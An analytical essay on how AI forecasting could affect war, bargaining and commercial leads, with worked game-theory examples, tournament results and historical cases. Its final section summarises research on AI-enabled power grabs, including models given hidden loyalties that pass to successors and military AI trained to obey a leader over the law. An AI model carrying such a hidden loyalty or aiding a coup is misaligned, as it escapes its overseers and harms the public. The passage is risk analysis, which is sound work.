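A trader with a better forecast profits from whoever takes the other side of the bet, but a government usually has to bargain with the rival it is forecasting, and they may fight if the bargaining fails. Better forecasts can help the government get more from a deal, and sometimes avoid a war. However, a good but imperfect forecast can also give it the confidence to make a demand that starts a war. Most of the support for these claims comes from mathematical models and past wars, because governments publish very little about how they use AI forecasts.

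### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

Even the winner of a war loses lives and money, so both sides would usually have been better off agreeing at the start to the settlement the war eventually produced. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states so often fail to do this.

Suppose two states, A and B, both want a territory worth 1, and a war would cost each side 0.1. If A has an 80% chance of winning, it can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, and B can expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Both would prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 to a war. The width of this range equals the two sides' combined costs, so some deal is always better for both than fighting, as long as they can divide the territory and neither enjoys taking risks.

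One reason they may miss the deal is private information. B knows more than A about its own army and its willingness to fight. B can't settle the matter by telling A, because a weak B would also claim to be strong to get better terms. Better forecasts could help by showing A what B won't honestly reveal.

The other main reason is a commitment problem, which arises when a state can't credibly promise to keep a deal. Suppose the territory yields 1 a year for three years, and a war now would decide who gets it for all three. B has a 60% chance of winning today, so it expects 0.6 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.7 from fighting. But A is building new missiles, and from next year B's chance will be only 20%. A war would then be worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so A wouldn't need to offer it more than that for the last two years. Even if A gave B all of this year's income, B would get only 1.3 from peace. A could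 promise to be generous later, but once it had the missiles, it would have no reason to keep its word.

B attacks in this example because it knows about the missiles. If B expected its chance of winning to stay at 60%, the two sides could agree on a split and avoid war. A better forecaster might therefore cause a war by warning a government that its rival is about to become much stronger.

### What a forecast is worth to the side making demands

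The effect of private information is easiest to see if A makes a single demand and B must accept it or fight. The territory is again worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A has an 80% chance of beating a weak B but only a 40% chance of beating a strong one. A weak B expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war, so it will accept any demand up to 0.9. A strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it will accept only demands up to 0.5.

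Suppose B is equally likely to be weak or strong, and A can't tell which. If A demands 0.5, B always accepts. If A demands 0.9, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, which leaves A with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. On average, A gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 from the larger demand. That is more than 0.5, so A demands 0.9, and war follows half the time.

With perfect foresight, A would demand 0.9 from a weak B and 0.5 from a strong one. There would be no wars, and A would average 0.7. A's gain would come entirely from avoiding the costs of war, and B would do no worse than before. A weak B would still get 0.1, and a strong B would get 0.5 without fighting for it.

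The result is different if B has a 70% chance of being strong. Demanding 0.9 would now give A an average of only 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, so A demands the safer 0.5 and there is no war. Perfect foresight would raise A's average to 0.62, but only because A would take 0.9 from a weak B that would otherwise give up only 0.5. Since there would have been no war anyway, A's gain comes entirely at B's expense.

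Now suppose A's forecast of B's strength is right 80% of the time. If the forecast is "weak", the chance that B is weak rises from 30% to 63%, and A does best by demanding 0.9. But when B is strong, the forecast wrongly labels it weak 20% of the time, so the chance of war rises from zero to 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. A's average payoff still rises to about 0.57, so A would want this forecast even though it makes war more likely.

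| A's forecast | A's average (B 50% likely to be strong) | Chance of war | A's average (B 70% likely to be strong) | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 50% | 0.50 | 0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.60 | 50% | 0.52 | 28% |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.64 | 10% | 0.57 | 14% |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.67 | 5% | 0.59 | 7% |
| Always right | 0.70 | 0% | 0.62 | 0% |

If A would have been cautious without a forecast, war is therefore most likely when the forecast is barely accurate enough for A to act on. In this example, that accuracy is about 54%, and the chance of war is 32%. War becomes less likely as accuracy rises further. If A would have been reckless without a forecast, any forecast good enough to change its behaviour makes war less likely.

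Overconfidence is worse still. If A believes its forecaster is right 80% of the time when the forecaster does no better than a coin toss, the chance of war in the cautious case is 35%, and A's average falls to 0.49, slightly less than without a forecaster. A government would find this mistake hard to catch, because testers use hundreds of scored questions to check an AI's calibration and serious crises are too rare to provide that many.

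The example also assumes that A has all the bargaining power. If B could reject a demand and make a counteroffer, it might keep some of the benefit of avoiding a war, and A would gain less from knowing B's strength. The same reasoning applies to ordinary diplomacy, with a failed trade negotiation in place of the war. A government that can estimate the lowest offer the other side will accept can ask for more, but if its estimate is too low, the talks may collapse.

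### Uncertainty about strength and about resolve

Different bargaining rules might prevent some of these wars. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, looked for results that hold under any rules, with any number of offers and with or without a mediator, as long as both sides remain free to fight.

Fey and Ramsay relied on a theorem called the revelation principle. According to this theorem, a mediator could reproduce the outcome of any negotiation between two states by privately asking each for its secrets and applying a fixed rule under which neither gains by lying. If no such rule guarantees peace, no form of negotiation can. They could therefore study all possible negotiations by studying this much simpler set of rules.

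They found that whether states can settle peacefully depends on what they are uncertain about. Suppose both states agree that A has a 60% chance of winning a war, but neither knows how much the other would mind the costs. An arbitrator can propose giving A 60% of what is in dispute and B 40%. Each would get the same share on average by fighting but would also bear the costs of war, so both accept, however low those costs are.

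Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. In the earlier example, a peaceful settlement must give a strong B at least 0.5. It must give a weak B just as much, because otherwise a weak B could pretend to be strong without risking war. A can therefore get at most 0.5. If B has a 60% chance of being weak, A's overall chance of winning is 64%, and it can expect 0.54 from a war. A would rather fight than accept 0.5, so no negotiation can guarantee peace. An outside power could close the gap by paying the two sides 0.04 to settle, a remedy that Fey and Ramsay also discuss.

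When B is equally likely to be weak or strong, A can expect exactly 0.5 from a war. An arbitrator could then barely keep the peace by proposing an even split, without any better forecasts. The 50% chance of war in the first version of the example therefore comes partly from letting A make a final demand.

This suggests that forecasts of military strength could do more to prevent war than forecasts of resolve, meaning a state's willingness to accept the losses of war. Fey and Ramsay give a historical example of each kind of uncertainty. In the 1930s, the British government knew a fair amount about Germany's weapons but not how far Hitler would go. In 1973, Egypt and Syria knew that Israel would defend itself but not how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. An AI forecaster might have found more evidence about the Israeli army's ability to cope, such as training records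 and deployment times, than about Hitler's intentions.

But a private forecast of how a war would go is itself private information about strength. If A's AI correctly predicts that a new drone tactic will defeat B's air defences, A will expect better terms than B thinks A deserves. A could show B the forecast, but B would have good reason to suspect that A had picked the most favourable one. In 1887, Bismarck could strengthen his position in talks with Russia by showing its ambassador the text of a secret treaty with Austria, because a treaty is much easier to believe than a rival's computer model.

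### Rivals that hide, deceive or choose at random

States can sometimes prove their strength easily. In 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army surrounded the town of Munfordville in Kentucky and demanded that the Union garrison surrender. The garrison's commander, John Wilder, suspected a bluff. A Confederate general let Wilder ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle. If proof were always this easy, private information would cause few wars, and a state with a poor forecaster could ask to see the evidence.

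*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) argues that states often keep such evidence secret because an enemy that sees it can prepare a better defence. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct attack on Kuwait, but only 3,000 to 5,000 from a "left hook" through the desert to the west. They could have shown Iraq that the left hook was possible, because the army navigated mostly with commercial GPS receivers and Iraqi agents could have bought similar ones in sporting goods shops. But Iraq would then have moved its troops. The plan stayed secret, and Iraq kept more than 80,000 soldiers along Kuwait's beaches and lost quickly.

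Iraq already had a reasonable idea of the size of the American force, since newspapers published the numbers. It would have gained much more from an AI that predicted that force's route. On Lindsey's account, such a forecast might even have prevented the war, because the United States would have had less to gain from fighting an enemy that knew the route in advance.

Overestimating an enemy can also lead to war. In 1756, the British government feared a French invasion across the English Channel and kept its ships and troops close to home. The French had no troop transports in the Channel ports and were only pretending to prepare for an invasion. They landed instead on the weakly defended British island of Minorca and soon took it. Britain declared war as soon as news of the landing reached London. An AI that relied on the reports reaching London could easily have made the same mistake, because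 many of them were false.

Armies have long deceived human analysts, and some of their methods should work on machines. In Egypt in 1940, the British put fake tanks and artillery to the south of the Italian army, surrounded them with real anti-aircraft guns to keep reconnaissance planes away, and attacked from the northwest. Lindsey cites a survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968, nearly three quarters of which involved surprise about the direction or location of the attack. An AI with access to satellite images, fuel purchases and intercepted messages would be harder to fool than a reconnaissance pilot, but a deceiver who knew which sources it used could falsify those too.

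A state can also make its choice unpredictable by choosing at random. Suppose B can attack in the north or the south, and has a 60% chance of success if A defends the wrong place and 30% if A defends the right one. If B's habits let A predict the choice and defend the right place 80% of the time, B's chance of success is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%. If B tosses a coin instead, even the best forecaster will be right only half the time, and B's chance rises to 45%. These numbers fit a case of Lindsey's model where both sides end up choosing at random.

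Randomising is less useful when one option is much better than the others. In 1943, the Allies had no good alternative to invading Sicily, and Churchill thought this was obvious to everyone. They could only try to make the Germans worry about Greece. Randomising also stops working once troops start to move, because a forecaster that couldn't predict the random choice may still infer it from the troop movements.

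AI forecasts that make surprise harder could raise or lower the risk of war, depending on how valuable surprise was to begin with, because in Lindsey's model war is most likely when surprise has a moderate value. If surprise is extremely valuable, the side that fears it makes a generous offer to avoid being attacked, and if it has very little value, the side with the secret reveals it and takes a deal.

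### When governments choose whether to learn

The discussion so far has assumed that each state knows its own strength. Real governments often don't, which is why they hold secret exercises and test weapons before deciding how hard to bargain. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to learn its own strength before a rival makes it an offer. The rival can't see whether the state has done so. AI forecasts and simulated battles could make this learning much cheaper.

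Suppose each side loses 0.1 from fighting a war, whoever wins, and the receiving state's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 35% to 65%. On average, that state would get 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war. If it can't learn more about its chances, the rival offers 0.4, the state accepts, and there is no war.

But an offer of 0.4 leaves the state undecided between peace and war, which is when more information would be most useful. If the state can learn its strength with almost no effort, it will do so, and it will fight if it turns out to be strong. The rival knows this and raises its offer to 0.45, but the state still refuses a third of the time.

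When learning has a moderate cost, the state learns only some of the time, and the rival has less reason to be generous. The following figures come from applying Gibilisco and colleagues' formulas to this example.

| Cost of learning (territory = 1) | What the state does | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.017 | Always learns its strength | 33% |
| Just below 0.0375 | Learns about 86% of the time | 43% |
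| Above 0.0375 | Never learns | 0% |

If AI reduced the cost of learning from 0.05 to 0.035, these two states would go from certain peace to a more than 40% chance of war. Reducing the cost almost to zero would lower that risk a little, but war would still be more likely than when neither state could learn anything. This happens because the forecast is private. If both sides could see it, they would know each other's prospects and could agree on a split.

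A state can also prevent a war by privately learning its own strength. When uncertainty is large compared with the losses a war would cause, the rival may make a low offer that the state would reject if it didn't know its own strength, but accept if it learned it was weak. So an AI forecast of how badly its army would perform could save a state from a war, if its government believes the forecast.

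### The argument that AI forecasts would make war less likely

*A Framework of Prediction Technologies* begins a series on the forum LessWrong about how AI prediction services would affect war. The series dates from the time of GPT-3, well before AI matched the best human forecasters. Its main guess is that these services will gradually make war less likely, mostly by raising the cost of war relative to peace. It has no mathematical model, and its guesses come with a warning to treat them with great caution.

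The series first considers whether AI would reduce private information. Some evidence from satellites is encouraging, since countries with reconnaissance satellites are less likely to be in military disputes with many casualties. But these countries also tend to be rich and powerful, which could explain part of the difference. The series argues that this effect of AI is doubtful because states want to stay unpredictable. When satellites made it harder to hide missile sites, governments looked for secrets elsewhere, for example by hacking, and they would probably respond to AI in the same way.

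It therefore distinguishes between wars among great powers and wars between a great power and a small one. It assumes that only great powers gain much better military forecasts. Looking only at private information, it concludes that war between a great power and a small one would become less likely, while the risk of war between two great powers would hardly change, since each would find ways to defeat the other's forecasts.

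The worked example supports the first half of this claim only if the great power's forecasts are very good or it would have been reckless without them. A cautious great power whose forecaster is right 80% of the time would start some wars it would otherwise have avoided. Even perfect forecasts could bring peace but leave the small power worse off, because a weak state could no longer get better terms by seeming strong. Another danger mentioned in the series is that small powers may be worse at randomising their plans, which would make them easier to attack.

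The series predicts that AI will help defenders more than attackers in war for the technology's first 5 to 15 years. Early warning makes surprise attacks less likely to succeed. An attacker needs to know in detail what the enemy will do, which requires a lot of data from inside the enemy's country, and the enemy can respond by randomising its actions. The series notes that its public sources may be biased here, since governments tend to publicise their defences and hide their plans for attack.

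An AI that could locate a rival's nuclear weapons would be the most frightening exception. A state that could find and destroy them all might attack without fearing retaliation, and a rival that suspected this might fire first. According to the series, such forecasts probably wouldn't have much influence, because nobody could check their accuracy without risking a nuclear war and the rival could build more weapons. The first reason is fairly strong. If a country has 100 missiles and the forecaster has an independent 99% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But the rival wouldn't know how good the forecaster is either, and its fear could be dangerous even if the forecaster would have failed.

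The series also suggests that AI could make peace more valuable. Cheap monitoring would help governments notice when someone breaks an agreement, so they could sign short contracts and revise them often instead of relying on broad alliances. They might admit risky partners on worse terms, then improve the terms if the partners behaved well. This would help only if governments trusted the same forecasts, and the series warns that each country might run its own national service and dismiss the others as propaganda.

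It presents the effect on voters as less certain. AI forecasts might help them learn sooner that a war is going badly, but politicians might use similar tools to manipulate them. One commenter objected that leaders can benefit from wars that hurt their countries. A dictator who faces unrest may start a war to unite the public, and may keep power even after losing it. Fighting could therefore serve his interests even if an AI correctly forecast defeat.

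### Evidence from real conflicts and governments

The best recent test of AI forecasts during a war is *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026). It gave five language models news about the conflict that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. It covered 11 points in time between February 27 and March 6, with 42 questions such as whether Iran could try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. At each point, the models could read only earlier articles. The war began after the models' training data ended, so they couldn't have memorised the outcomes.

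The models averaged 0.72 on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0.5 and perfect foresight scores 1. They did best on economic questions, at 0.79, and averaged 0.74 on the outbreak of the war. They scored 0.67 both on whether the conflict would spread and on political decisions. Their lowest score at any point was 0.55, just after Israel had invaded Lebanon and the number of countries involved had reached nine. The models could infer economic effects, such as a rise in gas prices after a halt in Qatari production, much more easily than they could predict what a government under threat would do next.

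These scores can't be compared with the results on ForecastBench because they aren't Brier scores. Each score is 1 minus the average gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.58, while a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.70. The researchers also chose the turning points in hindsight, so the questions may have favoured dramatic events. If 72% of the events had occurred, someone who answered 100% every time would also have scored 0.72. The researchers say the test isn't a benchmark, and it included no human forecasters for comparison.

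The models' reasoning shows how a rival might deceive them. On the eve of the attack, they generally forecast a serious risk of American strikes. But when the researchers asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave a lot of weight to reports of progress in talks in Geneva. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more weight to the military build-up and assigned diplomacy a much lower probability. A government planning a surprise attack would want its enemy's AI to read such hopeful reports.

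Iran and the United States could both have used models like these, so the test is weak evidence about what happens when only one side has a good forecaster. A private system with search tools and secret intelligence might have done much better, but no government has published a test of one.

Most of what governments have disclosed about AI forecasting concerns early warning. *A Framework of Prediction Technologies* describes EMBERS, a system from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. EMBERS used news, social media, exchange rates and food prices to forecast unrest in ten Latin American countries, down to the city and the day. It gave ten days' warning on average and forecast large protests in Brazil and Venezuela. The series also says that a Pentagon programme called GIDE could predict an adversary's preparations for war a few days ahead. That is enough time to evacuate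 an embassy or put troops on alert. But no public record shows that these systems, or the conflict forecasts that the Dutch foreign ministry uses, have helped a government get better terms in a negotiation.

Governments also use AI to avoid being predictable. Since 2007, a program called ARMOR has produced random patrol schedules for the police at Los Angeles airport, so that an attacker who watches the police for weeks can't learn when a checkpoint will be empty. The program still assigns more patrols to the more important targets. Militaries could plan submarine routes or missile movements similarly, which would limit what even an excellent forecaster could learn from their past behaviour.

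Officials may not change their strategy much in response to a rival's AI. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players had to respond to a nuclear-armed rival that was threatening an ally, and only one of the two groups knew how advanced the rival's AI was. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' strategies, and most players in both groups combined diplomacy or economic pressure with other measures.

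With so few players, the games could have missed a large effect. Even if 60% of one group and 30% of the other had chosen a military response, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The group that didn't know about the rival's AI used diplomacy more, partly to find out what the rival had. The games varied only what players knew about the rival's AI and gave nobody better forecasts, so the results can't show whether better forecasts would help.

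### Do secrets beat good forecasting?

Some people doubt that having spies guarantees a government better forecasts than an outsider with an AI and an internet connection. They often cite a claim that superforecasters with only public information beat intelligence analysts with classified data by 30%. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported this claim in 2013, during the IARPA forecasting tournament in which the Good Judgment Project took part.

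The comparison was not entirely fair because the two groups' forecasts were combined differently. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market with little trading. The project used its best method of combining individual forecasts, which gave more weight to people with good records and moved the average away from 50%. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the evidence in 2022, attributed much of the gap to this difference in method. When the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts.

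A tie is still surprising, since only one side could read the classified reports. It suggests that classified information adds little on a typical tournament question. If so, an AI lab with no spies could match an intelligence agency on most such questions, and an agency that combined its forecasts badly could improve a lot without recruiting more spies.

But an average over many questions can hide the value of a few secrets. Suppose an agency and an outsider both have a Brier score of 0.15, and the agency then recruits a spy who reveals the answers to 5 of the 100 questions. If those questions were of average difficulty, the agency's score improves only to 0.1425. This would look like a small gain on a leaderboard, even if one of the five questions was whether a neighbour was about to invade.

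## How long can a forecasting lead stay private?

A government with a well-placed spy may keep its advantage for years. A lead in AI forecasting probably ends sooner, because rivals can rent a similar model, copy published methods or wait for prices to fall. They would find it harder to get a model that a lab hasn't released, enough computing power for many thousands of forecasts, or another organisation's private data.

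However, a rival six months behind may stay six months behind for years. It will match today's best forecaster in six months, but by then the leader may have a better one. The gap in accuracy will still shrink if both approach the limit of what anyone can predict. Suppose the leader is 20 points short of that limit and halves the distance every year. A rival six months behind is about 28 points short. Two years later they are 5 and 7 points short, so the gap has fallen from 8 points to 2.

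### General models and specialised forecasters

*AI forecasting in 2026* (Metaculus, May 2026) estimates that a good scaffold is worth nine months of progress in the underlying model. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolds scored 5 to 11 points more per question than a simple bot running the same model. An 8-point lead, for example, means that when the simple bot gives 50% to something that happens, the better bot gives it about 54%. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the simple bot would need 5.6 to 12 months of model progress to catch up, and nine months is roughly the middle of that range.

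Astral Codex Ten used the nine-month figure in July, but noted that the figure was about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it too low. The same article said ordinary chatbots were 9 to 12 months behind. By November, Alexander put the lag at about six months, without explaining how he got the number. General models may have been catching up, but six months was already within the range that Metaculus's data allowed.

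Metaculus's best single-prompt bot fell from 2nd place to 18th, which suggests that scaffolds became more valuable, at least until spring 2026. But the larger field or the bot's older model may explain part of the fall. The bot that came 18th ran GPT-5.1, while the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a newer model.

### Open-weight models

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't take them back or see what people ask the model. Open-weight models therefore limit how long any general capability can stay private. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

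The lag is longer on some other tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. For cyber skills, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of 4 to 7 months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7.

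The gap is wider in research mathematics. First Proof (2026), a project that has experts grade AI proofs, gave five systems ten problems in October. The system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none. Reviewers thought it was generally weaker than the best model of December 2025, which puts it about ten months or more behind.

None of these tests involved forecasting, but Metaculus's spring tournament allows a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It gave many models the same prompt and news search. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, averaged 7.2 points, and the best closed one, GPT-5.1, averaged 11.3. At an improvement rate of 0.9 points a month, that gap equals four to five months. But OpenAI's o3 scored 8.5 and was nearly eight months older than the DeepSeek model, which suggests a lag of about eight months. The margins of error overlap,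 so it is unclear which estimate is better. Extra training can also narrow the gap. Mantic trained an open-weight model to forecast about as well as the best general models.

### Falling costs

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of forecasts followed the same trend, a forecast that costs $8 today would cost about $2.20 in six months and 62 cents in a year. The analysis with 1,024 branches would fall from about $8,200 to about $630 in a year, so a small charity could then afford an analysis that only a richer organisation would pay for now.

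Nobody has measured this fall in prices for forecasting itself. The leader's costs fall too, so it could spend the same money on 13 times as many forecasts. As prices fall, everyone can afford a forecaster as good as the previous best, but rivals might still not catch up with the leader's current one.

### Copying the leader

Much of the know-how is public. Nostreambot, whose code anyone may copy, finished 9th in Metaculus's autumn tournament and 11th in the spring, so a newcomer could start close to the top ten. In the autumn, bot makers' scores had almost no correlation with the hours they put in. Some makers in the top ten worked for less than 40 hours, and others worked full-time for more than four months.

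A developer can keep its lead after its method is published. The Forecasting Research Institute described Cassi AI's system in January 2026, and Cassi still topped ForecastBench in July with much the same design. But more systems were passing the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Until shortly before July, only a Google DeepMind system had done so, and by July 17 systems had. Torchcast, which took the top three places on that leaderboard, keeps its design private, so secrecy may have helped a little.

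A rival that can see what the leader does doesn't need the leader's AI forecaster. Traders can learn from prices, and a government that sees its neighbour stockpiling fuel can do the same without knowing what the neighbour's AI predicted.

### Models that labs don't release

Rivals cannot rent or download a model that its developer has not released. Axios reported on the debate about such models in November (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). According to Faisal (2026), who summarised the Axios report for the news site Paktechstan, more than two dozen sources described internal systems far more capable than anything Anthropic or OpenAI had released. The sources mentioned rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, but the summary contains nothing about forecasting.

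These models probably forecast better too. In Metaculus's first four tournaments, the choice of model mattered more than anything else about a bot. But a more capable model isn't always a better forecaster. GPT-5.2 scores four points higher than GPT-5.1 on Epoch AI's general index, yet it did slightly worse in Metaculus's spring comparison, though chance could explain that result.

Staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products to limited customers, or stop training more powerful ones. If a lab kept improving its models but stopped releasing them, its forecasting lead over its own customers would grow. At 0.9 points a month, the lead would reach about 22 points in two years. Startups that build scaffolds around rented models would fall behind too. If the lab instead stopped training more powerful models, open-weight developers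 could catch up, perhaps within a year at their present pace.

A lab can also train its strongest closed model on past forecasting questions. Outside researchers have done this with open-weight models, but they would need the lab's permission to do it with its closed model. Metaculus lists training closed models this way as an open research question. A lab could already have tried it privately, and outsiders would not know how much it helped.

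### Computing power

Winners of Metaculus's autumn tournament called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 times for the others. The top 15 spent about $1.40 on each question, and the lower half of the winners spent about $0.50. The extra spending may have improved their forecasts, though better bot makers may also have been willing to spend more. The spring comparison of models at two reasoning settings also suggests that spending more improves forecasts.

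Adding bots or scaffolding seems to bring diminishing returns. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well against the professionals, and larger teams did worse. First Proof reports a similar pattern in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36, while a system that ran the same model inside a scaffold solved nine for $1,888, more than 50 times as much.

Computing power probably limits how many questions a forecaster can cover more than how accurately it can answer them. At $1.40 each, 10,000 forecasts a day would cost about $5 million a year, which a hedge fund could afford but most of its competitors could not. Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If that causes shortages, firms with their own chips would have an advantage over those that rent, but there is no evidence yet that this has happened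 in forecasting.

### Data and past questions

Chandak and colleagues found that giving models relevant news excerpts raised their forecasting accuracy by 9 to 18%. The gains levelled off after five excerpts, so a larger news archive may add little unless it contains useful information that the smaller one lacks.

A lead based on private data could last longer, because rivals can't find the same facts by searching. For instance, a company's sales figures would probably help an AI predict whether the company will meet its revenue target. But Metaculus's review found no study that tested AI forecasters on an organisation's internal questions using its internal documents. The review warns that AI forecasters could be notably worse at such questions, since most models learn mainly from public data.

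A firm can also learn from its own record of resolved questions. When Metaculus used bots' past forecasts to correct their calibration, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016, which Metaculus describes as statistically significant but small in absolute terms. About a third of the winners in the autumn tournament looked up similar resolved questions, while none of the other survey respondents did.

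But rivals can build much of such a record from the news. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write three questions about each of 248,000 articles, then removed those that were unclear or gave away the answer, which left 52,183. A model trained on 10,000 carefully filtered questions did better than one trained on 30,000 unfiltered ones. The researchers released the questions, the code and the trained model, so a newcomer doesn't have to spend years collecting its own questions. Old questions also lose value, because they can't test a new model's forecasting if its training data already include the answers.

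A forecasting company might learn more from the questions its clients ask than from the answers. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a client is planning to take over a certain rival. If it is, there is a 50% chance that it will ask whether regulators would approve the deal. If it isn't, the chance is 1%. If the client asks, the probability that it is planning a takeover rises from 2% to about 50%. Public forecasters couldn't learn this from the news. No study has shown that anyone uses clients' questions this way, and contracts or insider-trading laws may forbid it. Clients could protect themselves by running an open-weight model on their own computers or by mixing the real question with decoys.

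### What six months is worth

At 0.9 points a month, a six-month lead is worth 5.4 points per question. Metaculus's scores compare the logarithms of probabilities, so they are easy to convert into betting profits. A gambler who follows Kelly's rule at fair odds multiplies their money by the probability they gave to the outcome, divided by the probability implied by the price. If the price were only as accurate as the forecasts of a six-month-old AI, a 5.4-point lead would make the gambler's money grow by about 5.5% per bet and double after about 13 independent bets.

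A six-month lead over every other AI may give a trader no advantage in a busy market, because prices there combine many forecasts and have so far been at least as accurate as the AI systems tested against them. If the trader could beat the price, six months would be a very long time in a fast market. With one good bet a day, they would double their money every two weeks and run out of people to bet against long before rivals caught up.

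In a negotiation, the value of a forecasting lead depends on when the parties sign. Suppose two governments spend a year negotiating a ten-year gas contract worth $1 billion a year. The seller's AI finds strong evidence that the market price will soon fall by 10% and stay there, and the buyer's AI will find it six months later. If they sign before then, the seller gains about $100 million a year, or $1 billion in total, and keeps it after the buyer catches up. If they sign at the end of the year, the forecast gains the seller nothing. The buyer could protect itself by refusing to hurry or by insisting on regular price reviews.

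A six-month lead matters much less in a long arms programme. If a submarine takes ten years to build, a state that uses AI to predict the need for it six months before its rival will finish about six months earlier. Ordinary construction delays could erase that lead. The rival may also see the shipyard on satellite images and start building without a good forecaster. A short lead would be more dangerous if the first state to finish could stop the other from finishing. But to start early, a state would have to trust a forecast about conditions ten years ahead, and almost all the evidence for AI's accuracy comes from questions about the next few months.

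### When a short lead becomes permanent

A lead can last indefinitely if it helps its owner improve at least as fast as rivals catch up. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and rivals close half of the gap each year. The leader uses its gains from being ahead to improve further, so each month of lead adds some fraction of a month over the next year. The lead lasts if that fraction stays at half or more.

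| Months added per month of lead, each year | Lead after one year | Lead after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 7.2 months | 10.4 months |

Rivals close half of the gap by copying, so the lead lasts only if the leader's spending on better forecasts restores at least that much. A leader can make a great deal of money and still lose its lead if that spending doesn't improve its forecasts enough to offset the copying.

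So far, trading profits don't seem to have produced a growing lead. The $2 million that Preseen's founder reported would pay for about 1.4 million forecasts at $1.40 each, but the bots that hobbyists built on small budgets compete with Preseen's. The Preseen bot that came third in Metaculus's spring cup was 40th partway through the summer one. Luck may explain some of that fall, but these results don't look like a growing lead. A large fund with a better private system might be using its profits to build one, and nobody outside would know.

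Data could also make a lead grow, because a better forecaster attracts more clients, whose questions could train it further. Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they added training questions, so part of this loop is plausible. But nobody has shown that training on clients' questions improves a model more than training on the thousands of questions rivals can write from the news.

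AI that improves AI is the strongest candidate for making a forecasting lead last. A lab with the best model could use it to build the next one sooner, and better forecasts could help the lab choose which experiments to run. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence from a new Epoch AI test that it can't yet. But a lead could start to grow well before AI can do all of the research, because the leader only has to speed up its work by more than rivals gain from copying it. If that happened, the lab's general lead in AI would also give it a lasting forecasting lead, even if it had never tried to build a forecaster.

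## Could superior forecasting help a small group concentrate power?

A lab with a lasting lead in AI would probably be better than everyone else at writing software, hacking and persuading people, as well as at forecasting. People who worry that such a lab could take power mostly have the first three abilities in mind, or the large number of AI workers it could run. Better forecasts could help the lab choose when to use these advantages and whom to target.

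### The argument about concentrated power

In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argues that the need for other people's help has always limited what powerful people can do. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. If AI could do their work, a few people with enough computers could carry out plans that most people would refuse to join. Ordinary people would also lose leverage, because strikes would achieve nothing if nobody needed their labour.

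Hadshar describes three ways a few people could end up making all the important decisions. They could seize an institution, for example in a military coup. They could become so rich that governments depend on them or can't restrain them. Or secrecy, rapid change and biased AI advisers could leave everyone else too confused to organise against them. Hadshar worries most about combinations of the three.

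Hadshar has also written with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden about AI-enabled coups. A government might train military AI to obey the president instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company might give its models a hidden loyalty that they pass on to their successors. A hacker might take over many military systems at once. None of these plots depends on unusually good forecasts.

Forecasting matters more in what Hadshar calls "overwhelming cognitive advantage", in which one actor has so much skilled AI labour that it can use superhuman strategy and persuasion to make others give up power. Hadshar concedes that this is even closer to science fiction than the coups, and says it would require a large intelligence explosion, where AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

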